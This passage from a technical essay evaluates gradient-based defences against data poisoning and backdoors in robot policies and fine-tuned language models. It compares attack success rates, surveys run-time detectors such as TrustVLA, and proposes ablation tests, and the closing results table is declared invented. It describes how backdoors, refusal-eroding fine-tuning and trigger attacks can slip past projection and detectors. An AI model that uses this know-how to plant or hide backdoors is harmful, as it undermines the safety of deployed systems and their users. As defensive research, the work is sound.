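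The trigger seems to have mattered more than the gradient conflict. With the original trigger, the rest of the paper's method reached an attack success rate of only 20.4%. Improving the trigger raised the success rate by 66 percentage points, while replacing shared training with the paper's method raised it by about 18.

Gradient conflict could hold back a crude backdoor. Suppose 5% of the data is poisoned, the clean and poison gradients both have length 1, and their cosine is −0.4. The average gradient then makes first-order progress of 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.33 on the poison, so training initially makes the policy worse at the attacker's task. The policy starts to learn the backdoor once the poison gradient is about eight times as long as the clean one, which can happen when the policy has nearly mastered the normal task and the clean gradient is small.

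Individual measurements would be hard to interpret. Almost a third of the readings from the shared run showed no conflict, although it contained poison throughout. The cosines in that run averaged −0.103, with 68% below zero, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 if they followed a bell curve.

To set a threshold, a defender would need to know the cosine between the gradients of two honest tasks, which neither paper reports. On LIBERO-Goal, the correct action in the same scene can depend on the instruction, so honest demonstrations also pair similar images with different movements. If a policy doesn't yet rely enough on the instruction, its gradients could conflict strongly even without poison.

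### Whether crude attacks also ruin the normal task

*ATAAT* argues that gradient conflict damages the normal task as well as the backdoor. If so, a team could detect crude attacks by checking whether the robot still works. Other experiments, including those in *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found much less damage. The next table compares normal-task success on LIBERO-Spatial. BadNet, an older attack on image classifiers, pairs a fixed visual patch with a malicious action.

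| Source | Model | Attack | Unpoisoned policy | Poisoned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATAAT* | OpenVLA-7B | BadNet | 91.5% | 4.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B | BadNet | 96.9% | 92.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA | GoBA | 84.7% | 79.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | GoBA | 97.6% | 86.2% |

Differences in the experiments could explain part of the gap. *ATAAT* poisoned 5% of the data, five times the share that Huang and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues measured success after further fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, which may have repaired earlier damage.

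The attacker's control over training also differs. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates attacks that contribute bad data from those that manipulate training, and counts BadVLA among those that manipulate training. With that control, BadVLA can leave normal performance almost intact. When *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack, the poisoned policy succeeded on 97.8% of normal LIBERO-Spatial trials and failed every triggered one. The 17.5% success rate on normal tasks in *ATAAT* is for a version of BadVLA adapted to attackers who don't control training, so it may partly reflect how well the adaptation worked.

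Some of the damage that Huang and colleagues measured may also have causes other than poison. On LIBERO-Long, GoBA lowered OpenVLA-OFT's normal-task success from 94.5% to 58.2%, but the 94.5% comes from a published evaluation whose protocol may differ. GoBA's training also started from the base OpenVLA weights, while Huang and colleagues started their own attack from a policy already trained on clean data for 150,000 steps. This probably helped their attack preserve the normal task.

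Conflict alone is unlikely to explain the collapse in *ATAAT*. In the calculation above, the average gradient still makes progress of 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.93 on the normal task. The poison gradient would have to be almost 48 times as long as the clean one to cancel that progress, and a policy that fails at its normal task should still have long clean gradients. The paper reports high training losses and large action errors for the failed runs, which show that training went badly but not that conflict was the cause.

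Other results in the same paper fit poorly with this explanation. Removing the conflict-lowering component from the paper's own attack reduced the attack success rate on LIBERO-10 to 3.2%, but normal-task success stayed at 88.1%. In another comparison, BadVLA succeeded on 95.1% of trials of an ordinary bowl-lifting task, though it is unclear from the paper whether this was the adapted version. I think conflict can stop a crude backdoor without breaking the normal task, so a robot that still does its job may contain either a failed backdoor or a working one.

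### What PCGrad did to a robot backdoor

The closest direct evidence on whether projection suppresses a robot backdoor is a comparison in the supplement to Huang and colleagues' paper. They added PCGrad, in its usual symmetric form and in a one-sided (asymmetric) form, to one version of their attack on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial.

| Correction | Attack success rate | Normal-task success rate |
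|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 89.4% |
| Symmetric PCGrad | 73.4% | 90.6% |
| One-sided PCGrad | 72.2% | 91.4% |

Both forms lowered attack success and raised normal-task success, and the one-sided form did so more. This matches the earlier analysis, in which correcting only the untrusted gradient protected the trusted task better. But the changes are too small to establish an effect. Each rate comes from 500 trials. If the trials are independent, the standard error is about 2.8 points for the 2.4-point fall in attack success and about 1.9 points for the 2-point rise in normal-task success. Huang and colleagues also give only one result for each method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

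The geometry predicts a small effect. Projection removes about 1% of the poison gradient's first-order progress on its own task at a cosine of −0.1, and 16% at −0.4. The comparison also used a version of the attack that already reduced conflict, which left projection less to correct than in ordinary training. A better test would apply projection to the crude attacks in *ATAAT*, but the paper doesn't include this test.

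The PCGrad comparison computed the gradient of the poisoned demonstrations separately, which an ordinary defender can't do without knowing which demonstrations are poisoned. A robotics team could instead compute a gradient for each contributor and correct it against the gradient from trusted demonstrations. If an attacker also submitted many clean recordings, averaging them with the poisoned ones could hide the conflict.

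Projection can help the attacker. Huang and colleagues also tested a projection rule designed for the attack, and it raised the success rate to 92.2% on the normal task and 78.6% on the attacker's.

Further training on trusted data didn't remove the backdoor. After 5,000 steps on clean demonstrations, the full attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore have come from the robot getting worse at manipulating objects in general.

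### Checking gradients before release

*ATAAT* recommends adding "gradient consistency verification" to the standard release process for robot policies, but it doesn't specify or test a procedure. No published study seems to have tested such a check against poisoned robot policies.

The paper's results suggest that a check for negative cosines would often catch the less effective attack. It could flag the adapted BadVLA, which had an attack success rate of 13.1%, and miss the attack that reached 83.5%. The check would also have to run while the training data was still available. A company that downloads a finished policy has no poisoned demonstrations from which to compute a gradient, unless it already knows the trigger and the attacker's task.

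Each robot recording contains many frames from a single attempt, which is an advantage for a check during training. A defender could average the gradient over each recording and compare it with the gradient from trusted demonstrations of the same task. For the dataset of Huang and colleagues, the defender would compare 500 gradients, five of them from poisoned recordings. Each average should be less noisy than the gradient of a short text example, though consecutive frames are similar and so add less information than independent examples would.

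*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a related method to choose useful robot demonstrations. It uses influence functions to estimate how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on a validation set. An example that should raise the validation loss gets a high score and becomes a candidate for removal. The method addresses data quality rather than poisoning, and it would also miss a poisoned recording that didn't affect performance on the validation tasks.

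Such a check might also have to handle a lot of data. Bühler and Schutera describe a community collection of 481 robot datasets with about 22,900 recordings. At the poison rate of roughly 1% in their main experiment, an attacker would contribute about 230 recordings. They leave open whether an attack would need that many, and how few poisoned recordings an auditor could detect.

### Monitoring the policy while it runs

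Some defences look for the backdoor when the trigger appears. They don't need the training data, and they can use the trigger's effect on the policy even if the backdoor's gradient never opposed the normal task's.

Circuit breakers monitor a model's internal activations and interrupt those that look abnormal. *ATAAT* tested them on an attack variant in which the attacker modifies the model's weights directly instead of contributing data to someone else's training run. They reduced the attack success rate from 94.5% to 45.2%, while five other defences left it between 65.3% and 91.6%. The paper doesn't report how circuit breakers affected normal-task success. Circuit breakers made the robot stop moving, so a false alarm could interrupt ordinary work.

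The paper also tested activation clustering, which separates inputs into two groups by the activations they produce in the model. This defence reduced the attack success rate of the data-poisoning variant from 83.5% to 27.1%. The results table gives a false-alarm rate of 18.4%, but the text gives 62.5%, apparently because the text swaps the figures for two defences. Even the lower rate would be a serious problem for a working robot.

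TrustVLA, the defence developed by Fu and colleagues, also tries to remove the trigger so that the robot can finish its task. It first records the policy's internal state during a small number of clean trials. For each token at each layer, it converts the scores for possible output tokens into a measure of uncertainty,

V / (E + 2V),

where V is the number of possible output tokens and E is the sum of their exponentiated scores. In the poisoned policies they studied, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform across the image. TrustVLA combines this with other signs of abnormal processing and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on the clean trials.

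After an alarm, TrustVLA uses the policy's attention to find small image regions that might contain the trigger. It covers each candidate in turn and checks whether the abnormal score returns to normal. If so, TrustVLA fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the edited image to the policy. If covering any of the regions doesn't restore a normal score, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

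Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on BadVLA and on INFUSE, an attack by Zhou and colleagues that survives later fine-tuning on clean data. They measured the share of normal-task success lost when the trigger is present. TrustVLA reduced this loss from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, averaged over four LIBERO suites. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered trials for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean trials for each attack. These results don't give the attack success rate, because Fu and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot completed a task chosen by the attacker.

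Results on a physical robot were less consistent. The trigger, a purple block, reduced success to 1 trial in 30 on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on one task and 24 of 30 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 without the trigger.

Other run-time defences also rely on attention. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) removes image tokens that receive abnormal attention. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) uses clean demonstrations to identify the objects relevant to a task, then edits suspicious areas elsewhere in the image. An attacker could presumably evade the second method by using a task object as the trigger.

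Fu and colleagues didn't test TrustVLA against the low-conflict attacks from the other two papers, and they make no claim about attackers who adapt to it. They also assume that the trigger occupies a small part of the image, so TrustVLA has nothing to paint over when the trigger is a word in the instruction, such as "!Imperio".

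## Testing a gradient defence before relying on it

A gradient defence may reduce harmful answers for reasons other than resolving gradient conflict. Most of these defences also add trusted data, change the loss and alter the size of the training steps, any of which could explain the improvement. A good test therefore compares the defence with simpler versions of itself, then tries it on kinds of poison its developers didn't have in mind.

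### Five training runs to compare

The plan below is for a defence like SafeGrad. Every run uses the same model, upload, optimiser and number of passes over the upload.

1. No defence: ordinary fine-tuning on the upload.
2. Mixed data: ordinary fine-tuning on the upload plus the trusted examples.
3. Alignment loss: a separate trusted batch at every step, with the same loss and weight as the full method, but no projection.
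4. Random projection: the alignment loss plus projection against a random direction.
5. Full method: the alignment loss plus projection against the trusted gradient.

The tester should also evaluate the original model, because its scores are what a provider would get by not training at all.

| Runs to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No defence and mixed data | Trusted examples help by themselves |
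| Mixed data and alignment loss | The form of the alignment loss helps |
| Alignment loss and random projection | Disturbing the user gradient helps, whatever the direction |
| Random projection and full method | Removing the part that opposes the trusted gradient helps |

The second comparison is fair only if the mixed-data run repeats the trusted examples until the model sees each one as often as it does under the full method. The alignment-loss run, which SafeGrad's published ablations leave out, should be done twice. Projection raises the trusted gradient's weight, so the tester should record the average weight under the full method and repeat the alignment-loss run with that weight fixed. If the repeat run matches the full method's results, the defender can use the larger weight and drop projection.

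The random direction needs some care too. A purely random one would be almost perpendicular to the user gradient, so projecting against it would remove almost nothing. A fair control has to conflict with the user gradient as strongly as the trusted gradient does. Let u be the user gradient scaled to length 1, c its cosine with the trusted gradient, and n a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to u. Whenever c is negative, the control direction is

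v = c·u + √(1 − c²)·n.

Projecting against v shortens the user gradient exactly as much as the real projection does, but at a cosine of −0.05 it leaves, on average, 99.75% of the conflict with the trusted gradient.

### An example from federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as phone owners or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a server, which combines them. The server can't inspect the data, so it has to judge each participant by the update. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server compute its own update g₀ on a small trusted dataset, with 100 examples by default. Participant i's update gᵢ then gets the score

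sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The server gives no weight to an update that opposes the trusted update g₀. It rescales the other updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores.

Cao and colleagues removed parts of this rule one at a time to see what each contributed, in tests on handwritten digits with a fifth of the participants malicious. Training on the trusted data alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for the full rule, so the participants' data improved accuracy. Keeping negative scores raised the error to 28% with no attack and 90% when malicious participants mislabelled their data. Without rescaling, the error was still 5% with no attack, but it reached 94% when malicious participants sent very large updates.

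A more recent test is harder to interpret. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained the last layer of a small image model to recognise sketches, using ten participants. When three participants planted a backdoor, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%. With five malicious participants, the rate fell from 31.3% to 4.0%.

No participant received a score of zero. Four fifths of each malicious participant's data was clean, so the poisoned updates were still mostly aligned with the trusted one. With five malicious participants, FLTrust only reduced their share of the total weight from 50% to 27%. Perifanis and Pavlidis think the rescaling also helped, because the backdoor's success fell by more than the weight did. A run with rescaling but equal weights would have tested this, but they don't report one.

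Their accuracy measure also can't show whether FLTrust held back honest participants. The model scored 97.66% before federated training and 97.64% after ordinary federated training with no attack. A server that ignored every participant would have kept the 97.66% and presumably avoided the backdoor. To detect that failure, the test needs a task that the original model does badly.

### Poison rates, including zero

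In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, all on image classifiers. About 73% of the papers tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets, and the papers' five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, although the damage can be severe. On CIFAR-100, a 100-category image dataset, undefended models trained on clean data averaged about 80% accuracy. With no poison in the data, the defences I-BAU and AIBD reduced accuracy to 39.6% and 3.6% respectively. At a 1% poison rate, AIBD held the attack success rate to 0.1%, but a model that misclassifies nearly every image will also rarely give the attacker's answer.

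A test should therefore start at 0% and 1% poison, then add at least one higher rate, such as 10%. Passing at a high rate doesn't guarantee passing at a low one. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, attacks succeeded against a defence called CBD 46% of the time at 1% poison, 13% at 5% and 38% at 20%. The tester should also report the number of poisoned examples. In an upload of 1,000 rows, 1% is ten examples, too few for most of the backdoors in the first section, so 10,000 rows would be better.

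An attack's failure is evidence for a defence only if the attack succeeds on an undefended model. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in tool-using agents with 31 poisoned and 156 clean examples. The backdoor worked in 90% of triggered tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but in none on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so even a useless defence would have appeared to stop the attack on Qwen.

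### Different kinds of poison

A defence needs separate test runs for harmful answers, triggered backdoors and ordinary data that erodes refusals. Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA, a projection defence that keeps adapter updates perpendicular to directions important for safety. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions with SaLoRA, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 82% before fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA training alone raised refusals to 95%, so most of the gain did not depend on the defence.

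When harmful answers made up 5% of the data, SaLoRA reduced the attack success rate only from 96% to 84% on that model, and from 94% to 88% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the smaller reduction could be due to chance. Tests using only harmless data would not have revealed this weakness.

It is especially important to test a gradient defence against poison that produces no gradient conflict. One suitable test is an attack that overfits a model to ten harmless questions and answers. In the survey's experiments, this attack reduced refusals from 74% to 6% on the Llama model and from 100% to 22% on the Qwen model.

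Li and colleagues also paired attacks with defences designed for a different stage of fine-tuning, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In the table, BackdoorUnalign is a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorUnalign | Antidote, which prunes weights after training | Attack success fell on one of five models, from 84% to 44% |
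| BackdoorUnalign | Safe LoRA, which projects adapter weights | Attack success fell on four of five models, by 8 to 26 points |
| LoRATK, a backdoor in a shared adapter | Safe LoRA | Attack success fell by about 4 points at most |
| BackdoorUnalign | BEAT, which looks for triggers in inputs | At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs |
| EmbedX, which tampers with token embeddings | Three defences applied before fine-tuning | Attack success stayed at 98% or more in all 27 tests |

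On one model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, Antidote raised the backdoor's success rate from 64% to 98% and raised compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger from 4% to 88%. A tester who measured only triggered requests would have missed the larger increase.

### Trusted data from another source

In SafeGrad's original tests, all the safety data came from one collection. A stricter test runs the full method twice, once with trusted data from the same collection as the poison and once with trusted data that other people wrote on other topics. The test prompts should come from a third source.

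Evidence from federated learning suggests the choice of trusted data could matter a lot. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust worked as long as the trusted data didn't differ too much from the participants' data. *XFED* (2026) reports that trusted data skewed towards one class reduced FLTrust's accuracy even with no attack, and made it more vulnerable to a newer attack. *FoggyTrust* (2026) says that when data varies between participants, the trusted data may not represent all of them, which makes the trust scores brittle.

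In *ATR-Bench* (2025), the accuracy of models trained with the FLTrust defence fell to 11.35% on handwritten digits in several tests with malicious participants and unevenly distributed data. That is exactly the share of 1s in the standard test set, so the models probably labelled every digit as 1.

### Attackers who know the defence

Li and colleagues argue that tests of a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works. About 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. FLTrust stayed accurate against attacks that its developers adapted to it, but later papers report attacks that damage it. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) cautions that researchers don't yet fully understand defences based on cosine similarity, and that these defences are known to be vulnerable to backdoors.

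Developers have little incentive to break their own defence, so someone else should run this part of the test. The testers should have the code, the settings and a stated amount of time and compute, and the paper should report their most successful attack rather than an average.

### What to measure

The most useful measure of a detector is the share of poison it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch almost nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Against EmbedX on one Qwen model, BEAT had an AUC of 0.926 but caught only 1% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. This can happen when a few clean inputs get the highest scores. If 7% of clean inputs score above every triggered input and the rest score below, the AUC is 0.93, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms catches no triggered inputs. Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high when poison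 is rare, as the earlier example of 1,000 rows showed.

For a defence that changes the updates, the tester needs to measure the harmful score, the attack success rate with and without the trigger, accuracy on the customer's task, and the share of safe requests the model refuses.

Tests should compare the defence's training time and peak memory with those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same hardware. Only about 5% of the reviewed papers report running time. FLTrust added 6.4% to running time in the sketch experiments, whereas some of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested failed to finish within ten hours.

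Every figure should also come from repeated runs. When Abad and colleagues ran one setting ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, while accuracy mostly stayed stable. Even the success rate without a defence can be unreliable. For BackdoorUnalign on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that rate was 56% in one of the survey's experiments but 4% and 8% in two others, though differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

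Testing all five versions on six datasets, with five runs each, takes 150 training runs. The datasets are clean data, harmful answers at two rates, a backdoor at two rates, and refusal-eroding data. To save compute, a tester could start with no defence, the alignment loss and the full method, and add the other two versions only if the full method does better than the alignment loss.

### Reading a table of results

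The numbers below are invented. Each version of the defence trained on three separate uploads of 10,000 rows: one clean, one with 5% harmful answers, and one with 100 examples of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Task accuracy comes from the first upload, the harmful score from the second, and attack success from the third. Each figure averages five runs, and differences of less than two points are within the usual variation.

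| Version | Harmful score | Attack success with trigger | Task accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 2% | 61% | none |
| No defence | 48% | 97% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Mixed data | 21% | 96% | 90% | 1.9 |
| Alignment loss | 9% | 97% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Random projection | 9% | 96% | 89% | 2.3 |
| Full method | 5% | 96% | 89% | 2.3 |

The defence cuts the harmful score by 43 points, or 90%, and lowers accuracy by one point. Adding trusted examples accounts for 27 of the 43 points, the alignment loss for 12, and projection for 4. An abstract that reported only the total would be accurate but would not show projection's small share. Random projection does no better than the alignment loss alone, so the direction of the projection matters. The last 4 points don't require projection if the alignment-loss run with a larger fixed weight also brings the harmful score down to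 5%.

The backdoor survives every version, and a safety test without the trigger could easily miss it. Unlike a real defender, the tester knows the trigger and the poisoned rows, and can inspect those rows' gradients. If their cosines with the trusted gradient were close to zero throughout training, projection had almost nothing to remove. If the cosines were clearly negative at first, projection did remove part of the gradient, but the model learned the trigger through other parameters, as in the two-parameter example.

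One more run can show whether the method can stop this backdoor at all. The tester adds a few harmful requests that contain the trigger, paired with refusals, to the trusted data and trains again with the full method. If attack success stays at 96%, even a well-chosen reference doesn't help. If it falls to 10%, the tester should repeat the alignment-loss run with the same additions to see whether projection caused the drop.
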